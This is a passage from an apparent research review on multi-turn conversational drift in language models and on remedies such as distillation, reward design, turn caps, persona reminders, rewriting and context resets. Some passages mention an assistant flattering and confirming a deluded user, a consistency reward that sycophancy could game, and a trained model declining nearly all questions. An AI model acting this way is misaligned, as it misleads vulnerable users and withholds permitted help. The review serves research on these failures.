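Part of the success depends on the test's simulated user, who reveals the remaining facts whatever the assistant says, so the assistant loses nothing by waiting for them. A real user who asks for a holiday plan may want a first draft to react to, and might find an assistant that keeps asking questions less useful.

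### Does the model learn to ignore its own mistakes?

*Same Evidence, Different Answers* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same method without the preliminary fine-tuning. In *Found in Conversation* the teacher writes the final answer, but here the student writes it and the teacher scores it token by token. This gives the student practice on its own answers. However, the teacher has to read whatever the student has written so far, so a mistake early in the answer can still mislead the teacher.

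The experiment compared several ways of training Qwen3-8B on about 6,000 sharded maths conversations. The table shows average scores over several turns. The other five tasks, which include programming and summarising, weren't part of the training.

| Training | Maths | Other five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9 | 36.9 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 65.9 | 46.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 74.8 | 34.9 |
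| Distillation from a 4B teacher | 67.9 | 48.7 |
| Distillation from a 14B teacher | 69.9 | 47.9 |
| Distillation from the model itself | 82.5 | 49.8 |

All three teachers read the complete problem, so none of them had drifted. The 14B model is better at maths than the student, yet it was a much worse teacher. Lin and colleagues suggest that a different model's way of writing is harder to match, which would make compatibility with the student more important than strength. On the other five tasks, the choice of teacher made little difference, and fine-tuning on the same conversations achieved 9.2 of the 12.9 points. The large advantage on maths may not be typical, because with the same method Qwen3-4B gained only 1.7 points and Llama 3.1 8B gained 7.0.

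In another experiment, the researchers tested the mechanism directly by giving Qwen3-8B complete maths problems along with a wrong solution that appeared to be its own. Before training, its accuracy fell from 90.2% to 33.0%. After training, it fell only to 89.3%. This is recovery in the sense the theory requires, because the error is still in the context but no longer causes another one. An assistant could also achieve this by ignoring everything it had written, including useful work. In a separate check, the trained model could still use a necessary fact from an assistant reply, but the check covered only one controlled case.

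*MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds supervision for the earlier turns. For those turns, the teacher reads the user's messages so far without the assistant's replies, so its input contains neither the student's mistakes nor the facts still to come. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on four tasks rose from 52.8% to 66.1%, but only to 61.6% without the supervision of earlier turns. Training the model to prevent bad replies as well as recover from them therefore improved accuracy more than training it only to recover.

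They also deleted all the earlier replies from the untrained model's conversations and had it answer again. When a program scored the answers directly, deletion raised maths accuracy by 17.8 points, compared with 16.9 for training. Deletion also raised accuracy on tool calls from 17% to 54%. These effects are far larger than the average gain in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, which tested mostly stronger models. Training may therefore have less to repair in a current commercial assistant than in a small open model.

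### Rewards instead of a teacher's probabilities

Reinforcement learning can use the same undrifted teacher as a source of rewards. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, reward a final answer $m$ of $n$ tokens if it is correct, and add a small bonus proportional to

$$R_s = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_0(m_t \mid q, m_{<t})\right)^{1/n}.$$

This is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the original model gives to each token of the answer after reading all the facts at once. Training uses only conversations where the model does worse than it would with a single message.

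On sharded maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 64% to 74% with fine-tuning, 80% with the reward for correct answers alone and 86% when the undrifted teacher's bonus was added. When the user instead began with wrong facts and corrected them later, accuracy was 67% before training, 69% with fine-tuning, 84% with the reward alone and 82% with the bonus added. Most of the improvement came from rewarding the model's own answers, while the bonus had a smaller and less consistent effect. But the bonus worked about as well without any check on correctness, so developers could try it where there is no answer key.

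Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, let the model write every turn during training. In 10% of the conversations, they withhold some facts and reward the model for saying that it can't answer. Training starts with complete problems and adds turns, up to five, as the model improves.

The measure is accuracy over several turns as a share of accuracy with all the pieces in one message. Training Qwen3-8B on its own conversations raised this share from 62.6% to 75.1%, while fine-tuning it on conversations by Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it only to 62.7%. Gemini's own share was 56.6%, so the comparison doesn't show whether the second gain was small because the data was off-policy or because the teacher had the same weakness. It is therefore not strong evidence against learning from demonstrations.

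Their ablations with Qwen3-1.7B show how much the reward for abstaining contributes. The share was 58.8% before training, 64.3% with rewards for correct answers only, and 71.9% with the usual 10% of unanswerable conversations. When 50% were unanswerable, it fell to 27.4% because the model declined to answer almost everything. Dropping the gradual increase in turns also lowered the share, to 63.2%, but that version trained for about 90 fewer steps, which may explain part of the difference.

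### Why the studies disagree about fine-tuning

Fine-tuning raised sharded maths scores by 10.9 points in *Found in Conversation* but did not raise them in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's sharded maths scores by about 10 points in *Breaking Contextual Inertia* and by 1.6 in *MAIGO*.

These experiments are all described as fine-tuning, but they used different kinds of training examples. The data in *Found in Conversation* taught the model to wait for missing facts, which prevents bad replies from entering the context. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* paired conversations the model had already got wrong with correct answers, which is close to a single round of DAgger. How well "fine-tuning" performs therefore doesn't always show how well demonstrations work.

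The amount of training matters too. The method with the single-message bonus added 22 points on maths for Qwen2.5-7B in its own paper, but 6.5 points when Zheng and colleagues ran it for 100 steps as a baseline. Every paper reports that its own method works best. Comparisons that change one thing within a single study are more trustworthy than rankings across studies.

### Longer conversations than in training

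None of these experiments trains a model on short conversations and then tests it on much longer ones. The conversations in *Found in Conversation* average a little over five turns. *TCOD* increases the length during training up to the limit it also uses for testing. The software agents work for dozens of turns, but they train on runs of similar length.

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* comes closest to testing length. After training on short maths conversations, four models had to summarise documents that arrived over several turns and totalled tens of thousands of tokens. Scores rose by 0.05 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for three models and stayed about the same for the fourth, so the training usually improved their use of long contexts and didn't damage it. But most of that length came from the user's documents, whereas the model's own text would make up far more of the context in an ordinary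 conversation of 50 turns.

DAgger's guarantee covers only the states a learner reaches during training, so it doesn't extend to turn 50 for a model that has only practised five-turn conversations. The model might still do well there, since withdrawing a wrong assumption is much the same skill at any turn. Researchers could test this by training models on five-turn conversations and evaluating them on 50-turn ones.

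### Persona

Success on tasks with checkable answers doesn't show that a persona is stable. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't establish that a model is safe or refuses properly in open conversation. They also warn that a model better at keeping track of a goal may hold on to a harmful one.

The single-message teacher is harder to build for a persona. Merging the user's messages into one removes the assistant's drifted replies but keeps everything the user wrote. Because emotional messages can move a model away from its default persona, a teacher given 80 of them at once could lose that persona immediately. Developers could show it only the system prompt and the latest message, but a good reply may depend on what the user confided earlier.

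Learning to rely less on earlier replies could weaken an assigned persona, because the model would have to get the character from the system prompt alone. But a single out-of-character reply would then influence later ones less. None of these accuracy experiments measured which effect is larger.

Developers can also reward consistency directly, as Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) do with multi-turn reinforcement learning. How much this helps depends on the measure of consistency. A reward based on questionnaires might improve only the model's descriptions of its role. A reward for resembling earlier replies is worse, because an assistant that flattered a deluded user in every turn would score perfectly. For a convincing test, developers would train the model on one measure and evaluate it on another, preferably its decisions late in conversations with real users.

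## What can be done during a conversation short of ending it?

The most effective measures change what the model reads before its next reply. Replacing the conversation with a clean statement of the user's request recovers much of the lost accuracy, but it can fail badly when the assistant's earlier replies contain information that exists nowhere else. Reminders slow the loss of an assigned persona but don't stop it. Asking a model to ignore part of the conversation is usually much less effective than removing it.

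### Capping the number of turns

Microsoft tried the crudest remedy, a cap on conversation length, in February 2023, soon after adding a chatbot to its Bing search engine. According to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*, the preview started without limits, and long conversations sometimes led to strange or even rude replies. Microsoft then announced in *The new Bing & Edge* that it would limit users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, because very long sessions could "confuse the underlying chat model". It said that most users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

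Microsoft relaxed the cap within weeks. gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* links the first increase, to eight turns, with a new tagging system that helped the model distinguish the user's words, search results and its own replies, although this link is the outlet's inference. When the cap rose to 10 turns on 8 March, a Microsoft executive quoted by Digital Trends (2023) cited steady progress on quality. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023) reported that users had 20 turns by the end of the month. These accounts explain Microsoft's decisions, but they don't show how many bad replies the cap prevented.

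With a cap on turns, anyone whose task needs one more message has to explain everything again and paste in any earlier work they want to keep. Even a five-turn cap would be too late to prevent the losses in sharded conversations, which mostly appear by the second or third turn. A cap is better suited to drift that builds up over a long time. The transcripts of Allan Brooks's delusional episode that Adler analysed are longer than the seven Harry Potter books combined, so a 20-turn cap would have forced Brooks to start again many times. But a determined user can explain the same theory again in each new chat.

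### Reminding the model of its persona

Operators can repeat a persona's instructions without interrupting the user. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* tested how often to do this and what to write. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. In each of 1,200 conversations, the student and the friend wrote 14 messages apiece. After every four messages, four judge models rated how strongly the student showed 18 symptoms, for a total between 0 and 54. Without reminders, the average total fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

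The researchers compared three kinds of reminder. The first was a two-sentence instruction to remember the persona in the system prompt. The second repeated the whole persona description. For the third, a separate model compared the latest ratings with the first ones and wrote a correction for the symptoms that had become too weak or too strong. The researchers gave reminders either on a fixed schedule or when the score had moved more than about four points from its first value. Each reminder stayed in the context for a single reply.

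| Reminder | Timing | Final score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences | Fixed | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences | When the score moved | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole persona | Fixed | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona | When the score moved | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction | When the score moved | 18.9 | 87% |

Waiting for the score to move gave no clear advantage, even though it led to more reminders than the fixed schedule. This may be because the persona has already slipped by the time the system reacts. The effect also wore off quickly. With the whole persona on a fixed schedule, the average score rose by 0.8 points between measurements when a reminder came in between, and fell by 5.2 when none did. (The second figure includes the decline before the first reminder, so it somewhat exaggerates the contrast.)

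The 87% covers only the period after reminders could start to work. Scores with specific corrections still fell by 7.7 points overall, and the fitted rate of decline accounts for only about 1.6 of those points, so most of the loss came before the first correction. Starting earlier might therefore help more than refining the trigger. The 87% may also be too optimistic, because the model writing the corrections saw the same 18 ratings that the researchers used to measure success. The corrections were meant to restore the behaviour the student showed at the first measurement, so they would also preserve any inaccuracy already present then.

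Reminders can also target an assistant's tendency to confirm a user's unsupported beliefs. Liu, Zheng and colleagues compared periodic grounding with a safety-minded persona given once and with no intervention in *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*. They ran 27 conversations of 12 turns each, using nine simulated users. On a scale from −1 to 4, periodic grounding lowered the average rating for confirming such beliefs by 0.55 points compared with no intervention. But it differed from the one-time persona by only 0.03 points (95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.18), so the pilot gives no reason to prefer repeated interventions. It is also too small, and too dependent on simulated users and judge models, to show what would happen with people in distress.

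### Repeating the user's messages

In sharded conversations, the important facts come from the user, so a program can repeat those instead. The team that created the sharded test tried repeating all the user's earlier messages at every turn, and repeating them once at the end. *ERGO* (Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues, 2025) reports averages over five tasks for both methods. GPT-4o scored 51.4 in ordinary sharded conversations, 57.4 with repetition at every turn and 66.3 with repetition once at the end. It scored 79.2 when the user gave everything in one message.

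A recap at the end isn't realistic, because a program can't predict which message will be the last. The result is still informative, because the model scored 13 points lower with the recap than with the single message, even though the final recap message also contained all the facts. The obvious difference is that the earlier conversation, including the model's own replies, was still in the context.

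### Rewriting the conversation as one request

Liu and colleagues attribute the losses to a mismatch between what users mean and what models assume. They use another model, which they call a mediator, to turn the conversation into one complete request, and the assistant answers that request without reading the conversation.

In their view, an assistant fills gaps in a request with whatever a typical user would want, so the mediator follows rules drawn from past failures. A model writes these rules by comparing failed conversations, five per task, with successful attempts at the same requests stated in full. Under one rule, the mediator takes facts only from the user and ignores the assistant's speculation.

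On four tasks, rewriting raised GPT-5.2's average score from 48.5 to 72.6, GPT-4o-mini's from 53.6 to 73.9 and that of a DeepSeek reasoning model from 60.8 to 81.9. This closed 55 to 62% of the gap to the scores the models get with a complete instruction. With GPT-4o-mini, an ordinary summary added 1.1 points, and a memory system that retrieves facts from earlier messages added 2.9. The researchers conclude that the model needs information about how the user wants to apply the facts, as well as the facts themselves.

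However, the gain doesn't show that misunderstood intentions caused the failures. Rewriting also removes the assistant's earlier replies from its input, which could help even if the assistant had understood the user perfectly. The experiment also can't show much about individual users' habits, since the simulated users all behaved in much the same way, as the researchers acknowledge.

A rewriter can also misread the conversation. In the fence example, it might copy the assistant's figure of 60 square metres into the request as though the user had supplied it. Nothing in the request would then indicate to the assistant that the figure was a guess.

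*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) tested this risk with a model that first infers what the user wants, then checks the assistant's replies against that inference and adds its findings to the context. The table shows the percentage of hard sharded problems that GPT-5-mini solved, by what the checking model could read during the first step.

| Help from the checking model | Maths | Code | Database |
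|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 16 | 4 |
| First step uses only the user's messages | 80 | 53 | 32 |
| First step uses the whole conversation | 40 | 11 | 8 |

In maths and code, using a checking model that read the assistant's replies too early was worse than using no checking model. Telling it to rely only on what the user had said didn't close the gap, but hiding the replies during the first step did. These results come from single runs on small sets of problems, so the exact figures aren't reliable. Liu and colleagues' mediator reads the whole conversation and still improves accuracy, so misreading isn't inevitable. Developers can lower the risk by hiding the assistant's replies from the rewriter, or by showing the rewritten request to the user, who would probably notice an invented detail such as a fence height.

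### Resetting when the model becomes uncertain

Rewriting at every turn is slow and costly, so Khalid and colleagues do it only when the model suddenly becomes less certain. They measure uncertainty as the average entropy of the probabilities from which the model chose each of the $n$ tokens in its reply:

$$\bar H^{(t)} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{v} P_i(v)\log P_i(v),$$

where $P_i(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $i$ of the reply at turn $t$. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token, and about 0.69 when it is split evenly between two. If $\bar H^{(t)} - \bar H^{(t-1)}$ exceeds a threshold, the model rewrites all the user's messages as one prompt and answers it in a fresh context. The conversation then continues from that answer.

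With this method, called ERGO, GPT-4o's average rose from 51.4 to 75.6, close to the 79.2 it scored with a single message. But the resets can't easily explain the whole gain. GPT-4o had about one reset for every 51 pieces of instruction, and a problem had about six pieces, so at most about 12% of its conversations would have included a reset. Even if each of those resets turned a score of 0 into 100, the average would rise by only 12 points, half the reported gain. The reset frequency is an average, though, and may have varied between tasks. Khalid and colleagues also took the scores without resets from the original sharded test instead of rerunning those conversations, so other differences between the experiments may have contributed to the gain.

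A comparison using Llama 3.1 8B gives better evidence on whether the timing of resets matters. On tasks that require calling software tools, resets triggered by entropy raised accuracy by 12.5 points, compared with 8.5 for resets at fixed intervals and 4.5 for random ones, even though the entropy trigger used the fewest resets. On database queries, entropy-triggered resets raised accuracy by 40 points, compared with 26 for fixed intervals, but they were also more than twice as frequent. Using entropy to trigger resets therefore seems to improve their timing, but resets at fixed intervals already provide much of the benefit.

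A rise in entropy is also an imperfect sign of drift. Entropy can stay low when a model is certain of a wrong assumption, and it can rise because a user has asked for a poem. The method also needs token probabilities, which a commercial provider may reveal only in part. For the OpenAI models, the researchers had access to probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each position.

### Why a faithful summary doesn't help

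The system in *Agentic Context Management* can also reset the conversation. It keeps its own statement of what the user wants and the parts of the earlier work that it judged correct, and discards everything else. On a complete set of 107 database problems, resetting raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 56.1% to 75.7%. Deleting the assistant's replies instead gave 69.2%.

An ordinary summary did not improve accuracy. When a model condensed the same conversations faithfully, without looking for errors, accuracy was between 47.7 and 53.3%. The model did not point out a mistake by the assistant in any of 340 such summaries. A good summary will include any wrong assumption made in the conversation, and may make it look more authoritative by leaving out the tentative way it arose.

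The successful resets helped by returning the model to the user's request, not by separating good replies from bad ones. In a separate test, the researchers checked which of 66 passages from the assistant's replies were still in the context after a reset. Only five remained, and none of them had been improving the model's accuracy.

### When the old replies are needed

Discarding the assistant's earlier replies is a problem whenever the user refers to them. Someone who writes "make the second sentence shorter" needs the assistant to know what the second sentence was. The problem is worse when an assistant uses tools, because its side of the conversation may hold the only record of what it has already checked.

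*Agentic Context Management* gives an extreme example, in which customer-service agents diagnose phone connection faults. Three models solved 68 to 79% of the cases with the full conversation in context. When the researchers deleted the assistant's messages, none of the models solved any cases, because the agents repeated the same checks until they ran out of steps. The system's more careful resets, which kept a record of earlier results, gave 58 to 72%. This is no better than keeping the full conversation, though with only 19 cases, each run three times, the difference could be due to chance.

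We can estimate when deletion is worth the risk. Let $f$ be the share of conversations that would fail with the old replies in place, $r$ the share of those failures that deletion turns into successes, and $d$ the share of successes that it turns into failures. Deletion raises the success rate if

$$f r > (1-f)d, \qquad\text{or}\qquad f > \frac{d}{r+d}.$$

When Li and colleagues replaced old replies with "Acknowledged", $r$ was 50.9% and $d$ was 14.7%. At those rates, deletion helps on average only if more than about 22% of conversations would otherwise fail. A provider whose assistant fails in 10% of conversations would do better to leave the history unchanged, unless it can tell which conversations are likely to fail. The threshold would be much higher for agents with tools, where $d$ can be close to 100%.

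Another option is to decide turn by turn whether the old replies are needed. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to do this for real chats with GPT-5.2, using features such as the kind of request and the length of the history. The classifier kept over 99% of the performance of the full history with 87% of the tokens, which saves money but doesn't improve the replies.

Systems can also select individual passages by relevance. *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (2026) reports that the most relevant 5% of a user's long history worked as well as all of it. Giving the model only the passages that contained the answer scored 15.6 points higher than giving it the full history, but the search missed necessary evidence for 39% of the questions. Finding the right passages therefore matters more than shortening the context.

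*SeDT* (Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the history but labels each of the user's messages "confirmed" or "uncertain", depending on its estimated relevance to the task. This method outperformed ordinary sharded conversations for all nine combinations of model and task. However, in the paper's worked example, the method labels the question the user wants answered as "uncertain", so it's doubtful that accurate labels explain the improvement.

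Users often know best which replies are out of date. *Mutable Transcripts* (2026) proposes a chat interface that lets them correct or remove earlier messages. This avoids misreadings by an automatic system, but users have to notice the problem, and they are unlikely to if they share the assistant's mistaken belief.

### When the error comes from the user

Most of these methods assume that the user's messages are correct and that errors probably come from the assistant's replies. This works for a maths problem, but for someone like Allan Brooks, a faithful rewrite of the user's messages would restate the delusion in fewer words.

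*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested whether models recover after a user pressures them with false claims. The simulated user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer to a factual question, such as whether toads are frogs, and then withdrew the claim or asked the model to ignore it. Seven open models with at most 14 billion parameters answered questions from two tests, giving 14 combinations of model and test. Shnaidman counted a combination as recovered only if the model behaved almost exactly as it did without the pressure.

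Withdrawing the claim, giving a stronger instruction to ignore it or asking the model to check itself led to recovery in only two or three of the 14 combinations. A neutral summary that removed the user's insistence worked in 11, and deleting the pressure worked in all 14. The last result is almost guaranteed, because deletion leaves nearly the same text as a conversation without pressure. The weak effect of the instructions is more informative, since telling the model to ignore what the user said earlier still leaves it all in the context.

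Adding reliable evidence raised average accuracy from 37% to 93%, even with the false claims still in place. The evidence came from the tests' own answer keys, so this is close to telling the model the answer. But the result suggests that an assistant with access to a trustworthy source can recover from a user's mistake without losing the rest of the conversation.

### What chat products do

According to Huang and colleagues, coding products such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor already clear old tool results or the model's earlier reasoning from the context, and some summarise the early conversation when the context is nearly full. Anthropic, which develops Claude Code, also describes ways for users to clear or compact the history themselves.

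These measures mainly deal with limited space. Automatic compaction starts when the context is nearly full, but a wrong assumption can cause harm by the second turn. *Agentic Context Management* found that a published method that condenses the history at regular intervals also came too late for most conversations. The method changed only 6 of 107 database conversations because the others ended too soon, and condensing more often lowered accuracy. In *ContextEcho*, compaction had almost no effect on persona, although a short anchoring text did have an effect.

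Two other measures leave the context unchanged. Suggesting a break may help the user reconsider, but the model reads the same conversation when the user returns. Switching to a stronger model may improve the next reply, but the new model still reads the old one's text, and in *ContextEcho*, most models changed their manner after reading a Claude agent's session. A switch would help more if the provider also gave the new model a checked summary. Companies that run their own models could also use activation capping, which acts on the model's internal state rather than the text.

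### Choosing a measure

| Measure | Kind of drift | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn cap | Any that builds up slowly | Microsoft's use in Bing, without published error rates | Users have to start again |
| Repeating the persona | Fading of an assigned persona | Slows the decline by 35–38% in simulations | Extra text, and the effect wears off |
| Correcting specific behaviour | Fading of an assigned persona | Slows the decline by 87%, but partly tuned to the measure | Constant monitoring by other models |
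| Periodic grounding | Confirming a user's false beliefs | 27 simulated conversations, no better than a one-time instruction | Repeated interventions |
| Repeating the user's messages | Falling accuracy | Recovers about a fifth to a half of GPT-4o's loss | Longer context, with old mistakes still in it |
| Rewriting as one request | Falling accuracy | Recovers 55–62% of the loss in sharded conversations | An extra model call and a risk of misreading |
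| Reset when entropy rises | Falling accuracy | Large reported gains that resets only partly explain | Access to token probabilities, and some lost details |
| Deleting old replies | Falling accuracy | Helps when the user's messages are complete, but fails completely with some tools | Loss of drafts, decisions and tool results |
| Ordinary summary | Running out of space | Often maintains quality in real chats, but doesn't restore accuracy in sharded ones | Can preserve mistakes |
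| Adding reliable evidence | Errors introduced by the user | Accuracy rises from 37% to 93% when the evidence comes from the answer key | A trustworthy source has to exist |
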